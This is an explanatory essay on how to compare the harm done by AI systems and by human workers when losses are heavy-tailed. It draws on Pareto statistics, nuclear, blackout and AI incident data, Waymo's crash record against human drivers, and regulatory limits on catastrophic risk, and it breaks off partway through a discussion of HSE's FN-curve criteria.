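# Comparing AI systems and human workers when rare errors cause most of the harm

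## How error rates, average losses and tail losses differ

Comparing an AI system with human workers means asking which does less harm when doing the same kind of work. The comparison matters most where mistakes can injure people or destroy property, as in driving, medicine and running live computer systems. Most errors in such work do little harm and a few do a great deal, so the AI system or worker with fewer errors may still be the more dangerous one. Assessors disagree about how to account for this. Some compare average harm, and some add a separate limit on catastrophes that applies whatever the average. Others hold that the worst events are too rare for their frequency to be measured, and ask for a reasoned argument that the system is safe. All three approaches draw on the same few ideas from the statistics of losses.

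### Two workers

Suppose a person and an AI system make the same kind of decision, such as approving payments. The person errs in 2% of decisions, and each error costs $2,000. The AI system errs in 0.5% of decisions. Out of every 1,000 errors it makes, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $20 million.

The AI system makes a quarter as many errors as the person, but its average loss per decision is more than two and a half times as large. The person's average loss is 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 per decision. The AI system's average error costs 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $20,000,000 = $20,999, so its average loss is 0.005 × $20,999, or about $105 per decision. About $100 of that comes from the $20 million error, which happens once in 200,000 decisions.

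Suppose a company runs a trial of 20,000 decisions before it buys the AI system. The chance that the trial contains no $20 million error is (1 − 0.000005)^20,000, or about 90%. In that case the company sees roughly 100 errors at $1,000 each, an average loss of $5 per decision, which is one-eighth of the person's $40. In the other 10% of trials, at least one $20 million error occurs and the average loss is about $1,005 or more, some 25 times the person's. No trial of this size can produce an average near the true figure of $105. The person's average loss is much easier to measure because 20,000 decisions contain about 400 errors, give or take 20, which is enough to estimate it to within about 5%.

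If the large error cost $7 million instead of $20 million, the AI system's average loss would fall to $40, the same as the person's. But a firm with $5 million in reserves could keep the person on indefinitely, while the AI system would eventually bankrupt it.

| Worker | Error rate | Average loss per decision | Errors above $1 million, per million decisions | Most likely result of a 20,000-decision trial |
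|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2% | $40 | 0 | about $40 |
| AI system, worst error $20 million | 0.5% | $105 | 5 | about $5 |
| AI system, worst error $7 million | 0.5% | $40 | 5 | about $5 |

### Error rate, expected loss and tail

The table lists three comparisons that people often confuse. An error rate is the share of tasks, or of units of exposure, in which something goes wrong, whatever the consequence. Exposure is the amount of work done, measured in units such as miles, flight hours, patients or tasks. For AI systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests miles, task-hours or tool calls (requests that the system makes to other software). It does not compute a rate when a record lists incidents but not the amount of work behind them. The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. An AI system that makes ten times as many decisions an hour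 as a person can have a lower error rate per decision but a higher one per hour.

Severity is how much harm one failure does, on a stated scale or in money, injuries or deaths. Expected loss combines severity with frequency: it is the long-run average harm per unit of exposure, which one finds by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, breaks expected loss into three factors:

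expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and hurts someone. In the payments example, it was set to one. Keeping it separate is useful because a better approval check lowers the chance of harm without making the AI system more accurate. The severity factor is harder to handle because it is an average. For the AI system above, it equals $20,999, but no single error costs that amount. Srivastava restricts the formula to harms with a numerical scale and requires anyone who uses it to disclose heavy tails.

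The tail is the upper end of the range of losses. Analysts usually draw it as an exceedance curve, which shows, for each size of loss, how often a loss at least that large occurs. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick build the curve by listing scenarios in order of damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they called a single number "not a big enough concept" for risk. Engineers still use both definitions. TU Delft's teaching text *Definition of Risk* gives the expected value first, then Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios as the more general definition.

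Exceedance curves show all three measures. The person's curve is at 2% for every loss up to $2,000 and then drops to zero. The AI system's curve starts at 0.5%, falls to 0.0005% beyond $1,000, and stays there up to $20 million. The height at the left edge is the error rate, and the far right is the tail. The area under the curve is the expected loss, which is $40 for the person (0.02 × $2,000) and about $105 for the AI system ($5 from the part up to $1,000 and about $100 from the part beyond it). The curves cross at $2,000, so neither worker is better at every size of loss, and ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give large losses.

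### The Pareto law

In some kinds of work, losses have a heavy tail, which means that larger losses become rarer so slowly that a few events can account for most of the total. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with two strangers picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall, but if their fortunes add up to $36 million, one of them most likely owns nearly all of it. Heavy-tailed losses are distributed like the fortunes, so a very bad year usually results from one very bad event.

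The standard model is the Pareto law. For losses above some minimum m, the probability that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Doubling a loss threshold divides the frequency of losses above it by 2^a, whatever the starting threshold. With a = 1.25, losses above $1 million are about 2.4 times as frequent as losses above $2 million, and the same ratio holds between $1 billion and $2 billion. On an exceedance curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with slope −a.

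Such a distribution has a finite mean only if a is greater than 1. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, which can be divided into bands that each cover twice the range of the one before (losses from m to 2m, from 2m to 4m, and so on). From one band to the next, the width doubles and the height falls by a factor of 2^a, so the area changes by a factor of 2^(1−a). If a is greater than 1, the bands shrink by a constant factor, so the total area is finite and the mean is a·m/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, each band is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Any sample still has an average, but that average tends to climb as data accumulate and never settles.

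The variance, which measures spread, depends on squared losses, so it exists only when the tail is thinner, with a above 2. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance does not. The usual margin of error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. A spreadsheet can still calculate this from a sample, but ordinary error bars are unreliable in this range because there is no true standard deviation to estimate.

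Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that models with an infinite mean often fit recorded losses better than the alternatives, even though the world contains a finite amount of money. An analyst can cap the losses, but the resulting average then depends on the cap chosen. They also warn that the usual benefit of pooling can reverse. With thin tails, spreading work over many independent units makes the average loss per unit more predictable. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that pooling makes the loss per unit worse for independent Pareto losses without a finite mean, because the average of several losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given level.

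### Why averages settle slowly and usually come out low

Even when the mean exists, it can be very hard to measure. With a = 1.25 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the mean is $5,000, although half of all errors cost less than about $1,750. One error in 32 costs more than $16,000, and these errors account for half of the total cost. One in 100,000 costs more than $10 million, and these account for a tenth of the total. A sample of a few thousand errors will most likely contain none of those largest errors, so its average will leave out the tenth of the true mean that they contribute.

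*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives the rate at which the error in an average loss shrinks as data are added. For the distributions that sums of heavy-tailed losses approach, the typical deviation of a sum of n losses grows as n^(1/a), where a is smaller for heavier tails. Dividing by n to get the average leaves an error that shrinks as n^(1/a − 1). With a = 2, this is the square-root rule, n^(−0.5), and halving the error takes four times the data. With a = 1.25, the error shrinks as n^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times the data. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times the data, compared with 100 times under the square-root rule.

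*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* tabulates how many observations a one-sided heavy-tailed distribution needs to match 30 from a bell curve. The number is 79 at a tail index of 1.75, 737 at 1.5, and about 1.9 million at 1.25. An evaluator who knows only that the index is between 1.25 and 1.5 therefore cannot tell whether hundreds of errors would be enough or millions would be needed. Taleb calculates that even a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, which has finite variance, needs 543 observations to match the 30.

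The sample mean usually falls below the true mean. A single loss drawn from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a has a probability of 1 − ((a − 1)/a)^a of falling below the mean, which is 87% at a = 1.25. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) puts this probability above 90% at a = 1.15, roughly the value behind the popular "80/20" rule.

When losses have a finite variance, the average of a large sample is about equally likely to land above or below the true mean. It is more likely to land below if the tail exponent a is between 1 and 2, because the sample average minus the true mean, suitably rescaled, then approaches a lopsided distribution known as a stable law. *On the density of the supremum of a stable process* (2011) gives the chance that such a variable is positive as 1 − 1/a, which is 20% at a = 1.25. Four in five large trials will then understate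 the average loss. More data will shrink the shortfall, at the slow rate already given, but will not change that proportion.

The sample mean is unbiased in the technical sense, because the one trial in five that overshoots does so by enough to balance the other four. Likewise, in the payments example, nine trials in ten show $5, the tenth shows $1,005 or more, and the average over all possible trials is $105. But a company runs only one trial of each system. If it tests several heavy-tailed systems and buys the one with the lowest average loss, it is likely to pick one whose rare, large losses did not occur during the trial.

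An analyst can partly get round the problem by estimating the tail index a, which takes much less data, and then calculating the mean from the formula a·m/(a − 1), where m is the minimum loss. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb used a version of this method, with a ceiling on the possible toll, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). When they included the smaller wars, the mean they inferred from the tail was almost three times the plain average of the recorded casualties. The method assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest event on record. The estimated mean is also very sensitive to small changes in a when a is close to 1. With a minimum loss of $1,000, the mean is $3,500 at a = 1.4, $5,000 at 1.25 and $11,000 at 1.1.

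### What accident records show

Nuclear power has one of the longest accident records that includes a cost for each event. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and gives the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting a death as $6 million. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million, measured per operating reactor, fell from the 1970s on and later levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per year. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

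The tail grew heavier even as the median loss fell. Before 1980, the frequency of large losses fell exponentially with size. After 1980, large losses followed a Pareto law with a tail index of about 0.55, which is far too low for the distribution to have a finite mean. The Fukushima accident of 2011 alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. The samples are small, with 44 accidents above the threshold before 1980 and 59 after. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting of minor accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979 may explain part of the fall in the median, but this would not explain a loss as large as Fukushima's.

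They also calculated how a cap on losses affects the average. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima did, the expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident is ten times as costly, it is about $5.5 billion. The industry's expected loss thus depends heavily on an assumption about an event nobody has seen. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, used a different method to examine a public list of 216 nuclear incidents and accidents. His estimates of the index at three thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. He noted that the dataset was small but still thought an infinite mean very likely.

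Electricity blackouts show the same pattern with far more data, so small samples cannot be the whole explanation. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) analysed the outage records of five US utilities, each with between 2,706 and 7,000 events over 6 to 17 years. The estimated tail indices were 0.83, 0.73, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.47. At the first utility, the costliest tenth of events each cost at least $1.05 per customer, and the largest cost $5,063 per customer.

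To make the test fairer to averages, Ahmad and Dobson then capped the possible cost at that of a total blackout lasting a month. For four of the five utilities, estimating the mean cost of a large event as precisely as the mean of its logarithm would still take at least a hundred times as many events. They recommend reporting the average logarithm instead. It can be estimated from far fewer events, but it describes the order of magnitude of a large blackout and cannot be used as a sum of money. They also reject expected shortfall (the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases) for these data, because it too requires a mean. Their earlier paper, *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024), is more cautious about the tail. It leaves open whether a power law is decisively the best fit and how far the fitted line can be extended beyond the largest recorded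 event.

Other fields give similar numbers. Chen and Wang gather published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight banking indices are below 1, but only two are below it by a statistically significant margin, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), which adds that no one can be certain that a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. Still, people ran the reactors, grids and banks in these records, so the payments example, which assumes that every human error costs $2,000, favors human workers more than the evidence warrants.

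The record for AI systems is short and so far consists mostly of incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents grew about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. The largest losses, however, appear to have risen. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements from Google's AI search feature. The incident index comes from the lead author's own firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the market for AI insurance, and the paper calls the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions.

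The rise in the largest losses may also reflect the number of incidents, which roughly quadrupled over those two years. The largest of four times as many losses tends to be bigger even if the distribution has not changed, and under a Pareto law with a = 1.25 it would typically be about three times as big. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far greater than that, but it is based on two cases picked from news and court records. To tell a heavier tail from a larger sample, an analyst would need the cost of every incident, including small ones, and data on how much the systems were used.

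## The case for comparing average harm

The simplest rule for choosing between an AI system and a person is to give the work to whichever causes less harm on average. People who hold this view count a rare disaster as its size times its probability, like any other loss, and give it no extra weight for being dramatic or new. They also count the harm that continues while a decision is pending. If an AI system would do a job more safely than the people now doing it, every month spent waiting for proof about rare disasters leads to deaths that switching would have prevented, although nobody can identify the victims.

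Most of this argument concerns driving. Road deaths are frequent, and one operator of driverless taxis publishes its crashes and mileage, so researchers can test the view against data.

### Judging AI against the alternative

In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom makes the moral case for comparing average harm. In October 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a well-known San Francisco cat, and The New York Times put the death on its front page. Bloom thinks such coverage focuses on the wrong question, because driverless taxis will inevitably kill sometimes, just as chatbots will sometimes give bad medical advice. A car buyer worried about safety compares the Honda Civic's record with those of other cars, rather than asking whether anyone has ever died in one.

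Bloom blames two biases. People give too much weight to vivid cases, and they prefer whatever arrangement they already have, so they compare the new technology with perfection. To show the second bias, he reverses the situation. Suppose all taxis had always driven themselves and someone proposed switching to human drivers, which would cause five more deaths a year in a city like San Francisco. He argues that anyone who campaigned successfully for the switch would be responsible for those deaths, and that people who now keep Waymo's cars off the road therefore bear some responsibility for the deaths that follow.

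Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, objected that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. He made the point in GHSA's 2026 statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

Bloom's reversal works because he takes the five deaths as given. It shows that a familiar risk deserves no special tolerance, but it does not help anyone choose when the death rates are uncertain, especially for the newer option. His advice to discount vivid cases makes sense when extreme events add little to the total harm, because one striking accident then carries little information. But when a few events cause most of the harm, such an accident may be the first sign of the losses that matter most.

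### Positive risk balance

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, made the comparison a condition for licensing. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's second rule allows the licensing of automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, now usually shortened to "positive risk balance". Under the third rule, technically unavoidable risks do not count against automated driving if the balance is positive. The sixth adds that introducing such systems "may be socially and ethically mandated". Luetge, a commission member, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that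 few if any ethics codes this broad had preceded the regulation itself.

The ministry's summary of the findings, which iMOVE reproduced, called automated driving an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. This drops the commission's "may be" and replaces harm with a count of accidents. In the payments example, the AI system made a quarter as many errors as the person but did more than twice the damage, so it would pass the ministry's test and fail the commission's.

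The commission did not rely on the average alone. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be justified if this lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared such programming with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A system that cut total deaths by moving danger from passengers to pedestrians would seem to fail the condition that everyone's risk fall equally. Under Rule 14, automated driving is acceptable only if attacks or inherent weaknesses cannot do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". A large enough failure could breach this rule even if the average stayed favorable.

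### What waiting costs

A positive balance could mean 10% less harm than human drivers cause or 90% less, so a regulator has to decide how large a reduction to require. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tried to quantify this choice. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

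Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, document the model behind the comparison. The user supplies the growth in travel, the trend in the safety of ordinary cars, the speed at which driverless cars spread, their effect on demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then estimates road deaths for each year with and without them. Kalra and Groves stress that it does not predict any of these inputs. In simplified form, the calculation for one year is:

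lives saved = deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. At that level, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and drive 5% of all miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save about 26,600. The total number of lives saved over time therefore depends mostly on how soon cars reach the second stage.

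RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures the researchers examined. In one, autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

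The 10% policy also saved more lives in futures other than these two. According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, it did so under nearly all conditions in the short term and under all conditions in the long term.

The long-term result depends heavily on its starting assumptions, because cars that begin safer than people and then improve will save more lives the earlier they arrive, unless they cause a great deal of extra driving. Showing that a car is 10% safer is a harder practical problem, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do it. The inputs also leave out single failures that kill many people. Kalra did warn of a related danger, that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She put the right threshold somewhere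 between "just better" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and had earlier worked on the Google project that became Waymo, and said this had not influenced the research.

Neither scenario has happened. Waymo's cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year, while human drivers in the United States drive roughly 3 trillion a year. But Waymo's cars are far more than 10% safer than human drivers on most of the measures Waymo reports.

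### Waymo's record

The main evidence for the average-harm view is a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, which Waymo publishes on its website. The latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%.

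These two figures are enough to recover the counts. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, or 55 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.9482) and Waymo had 3. The city figures also add up to 3, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
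|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The injury rows give two points on an exceedance curve, any injury and serious injury. Waymo's curve is lower at both points, and the gap is proportionally larger for serious injury. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected of human drivers is serious, compared with about 1 in 60 of Waymo's. Within the range these data cover, Waymo's injury crashes are therefore both less frequent and less likely to be serious.

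Three crashes is a small number, and chance could have made it lower or higher. The standard treatment assumes that crashes occur independently at a steady rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. This gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes for the long-run average over this distance. If the true average were 8.77, three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.62, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the interval by the 58 crashes expected gives 1% to 15% of the human number, or a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

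The benchmark also has sampling error, but it is based on billions of miles of human driving, so this error adds almost nothing to the width of the interval. Misclassified crashes matter more. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the case "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. If three more crashes should have been counted as serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of roughly 77% to 96%.

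In its previous release, which covered data through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes than expected, or 47 fewer, which implies that about three occurred. The reduction has since risen to 95% because the expected number grew from about 50 to 58 while the observed number stayed at about three.

That will probably change with the next release. In July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the center line and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously hurt. A federal crash report reproduced by The Machine Record describes an October collision in Atlanta in which a speeding car hit another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo. Two of the speeding car's passengers alleged serious injuries. Both crashes would count against Waymo if the police reports confirm the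 injuries, because the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault for both kinds of driver.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Companies that run driverless cars must report even minor contacts to the US government, but human drivers often don't report them. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It takes the human figures from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are by the measure applied to Waymo.

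Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. First, because crash rates differ between neighborhoods, it weights the human rate in each part of a county by the share of its own miles driven there. Second, it corrects for under-reporting. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate for "any reported injury" by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbags in this way, which if anything favors human drivers. It also does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

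The location adjustment deserves the most scrutiny. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers, because the human benchmark is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles there, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. An independent study can be used to check how much the comparison depends on this adjustment.

### Independent analyses and other operators

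In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They cut down the automated crash figures rather than scaling up the human ones. To do this, they read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, including 64 crashes involving a driverless Waymo. Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

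Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 3% higher.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo uses 6.71, or about 4.6 before correcting for under-reporting, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Geography probably explains much of the gap, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's overall result for serious injuries is most sensitive to its San Francisco benchmark. If that benchmark were also too high by a factor of 3.6, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers across all five areas would fall from 58 to about 34, and the estimated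 reduction would still be 91%, down from 95%.

Empty cars explain part of the gap in injuries. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deploy are down by a similar amount. Other critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Which human drivers to compare with is a separate question, but the age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study over 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

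No such comparison exists for other operators. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving vehicles from General Motors' Cruise and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate rates because neither company publishes the necessary mileage. Cruise ended driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber's program also closed after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo, which has the good record, stayed in business partly because it had no such crash, so a new operator's average could be much worse. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" but thought the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

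### What the record shows about the tail

Serious injury is the highest severity threshold at which Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. It does not test deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough to detect a difference statistically. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crash involvements. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

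The same rate over 271.3 million miles gives roughly six fatal crashes, but this is only a rough guide because Waymo's mix of cities and streets has changed. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo by late August, none of which was considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers hit empty Waymos from behind. In the third, a human driver struck a pedestrian, whose body hit the side of an empty Waymo. The difference between three fatal crashes and the expected six could easily be luck, since a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 90% below the human rate to 46% above it.

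If all three fatal crashes took place in the five areas by the end of June, they account for all of Waymo's serious-injury count. About 52 of the 55 serious crashes avoided would then be non-fatal, and the reduction in fatal crashes would be only about 50%. Excluding crashes that others caused would lower Waymo's fatal count to zero, but it would also lower the number expected from human drivers. If human drivers are at fault in half of their fatal crashes, the expected number falls from six to three, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have no at-fault fatal crashes about 5% of the time. A count of zero is therefore encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the injury data.

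Waymo scores each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that kills ten people counts once, the same as one that breaks a driver's leg. There are good reasons to do this, since the method is common in road safety research, it includes people outside the Waymo, and the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. But the comparison therefore measures only how often crashes pass an injury threshold, and nobody can calculate the expected number of deaths from it. Waymo's (2026) figure of at least 841 people who avoided injury is the number of injury crashes avoided, counting one person per crash.

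The record also combines every software version since the service began. Pooling gives more statistical power, and most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. But the newest version has few miles of its own in which a new fault could show up. At 4 million miles a week, a version that runs for a month covers about 16 million miles. Even if it were as deadly as human drivers, it would have about a 70% chance of no fatal crash over that distance. A single fault could also affect every car at once, which would break the Poisson assumption that crashes are independent. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. The record also omits freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, and their higher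 speeds make minor outcomes less likely.

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to support the claim that its cars are safe enough, and reviews it before releasing each version of the system. It does not treat the comparison as proof of that claim.

A defender of the average-harm view can reply that a hypothetical disaster must still be weighted by its probability, and can ask how likely it would have to be to change the answer. Taken at face value, three fatal crashes instead of six means one fewer per 90 million miles. A failure that killed 100 people would cancel that benefit if it happened once in 9 billion miles, or about once in 43 years at the present mileage. Anyone who thinks such a failure is much rarer than that should want the cars on the road. But a fleet that did carry this risk would have a 97% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without the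 disaster, so Waymo's record is very weak evidence that its fleet doesn't carry it.

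## The case for a separate limit on catastrophes

If only average harm matters, a driverless fleet is acceptable even if it carries some risk of a failure that kills 100 people, as long as it prevents enough ordinary crashes to compensate. Many safety regulators will accept that trade only up to a point. They hold that the frequency of disasters needs its own limit, which a system must stay within however well it performs the rest of the time.

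In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that a rule which only balances costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. HSE believes society rejects some hazards because harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Some evaluators of AI agents make a similar separation. A Princeton group, for example, leaves safety out of the overall average of its reliability metrics.

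### Farmer's curve

The idea of a ceiling that depends on the size of the accident comes from nuclear power. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected in 1967 to judging a reactor only by its "maximum credible accident", since smaller accidents were much more likely. He proposed plotting every foreseeable accident by its estimated frequency and its size, measured by the radioactive iodine released, and drawing a limit line across the chart.

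On logarithmic axes, Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident that released ten times as much iodine had to be about 32 times as rare. An accident on the line could therefore contribute only about a third as much to average harm as one a tenth of its size. Farmer proposed the line in addition to a limit on average harm of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. Later British papers, including one he co-wrote, gave the line a slope of −1.

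Regulators later replaced radioactivity with deaths and individual accidents with cumulative frequencies. The result is the frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which is an exceedance curve with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form of the limit:

frequency of accidents killing n or more people ≤ C / n^α

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. The textbook calls the limit risk neutral if α is 1. If α is 2, the limit is risk averse, because an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times as rare.

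A slope of −1 is neutral because the product of frequency and deaths is the same at every point on the line, as Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines*. An accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years causes 0.01 deaths a year on average, and so does one that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. If a system can have accidents of every size and its curve follows the line, accidents that kill between 10 and 20 people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill between 100 and 200. With a slope of −2, the number of deaths halves each time the size of the accidents doubles.

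The line is also a Pareto law, and a slope of −1 corresponds to a tail index of 1, where the mean becomes infinite. A neutral line therefore limits average deaths only if the number of deaths in a single accident has an upper limit.

### The figures in use

HSE's ceiling applies to accidents that kill at least 50 people. HSE proposes to treat the risk from a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, as intolerable if the estimated frequency of such an accident is more than one in 5,000 per year. It based this figure on a study of one place, the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this one may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

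HSE also limits the risk to each individual, at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. These limits cannot replace the ceiling, because they don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. If a plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing all 1,000 of its neighbors, each neighbor's risk is only half the permitted maximum.

To judge accidents of other sizes, HSE must extend its single point into a line. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1. The table compares that line with a steeper one through the same point.

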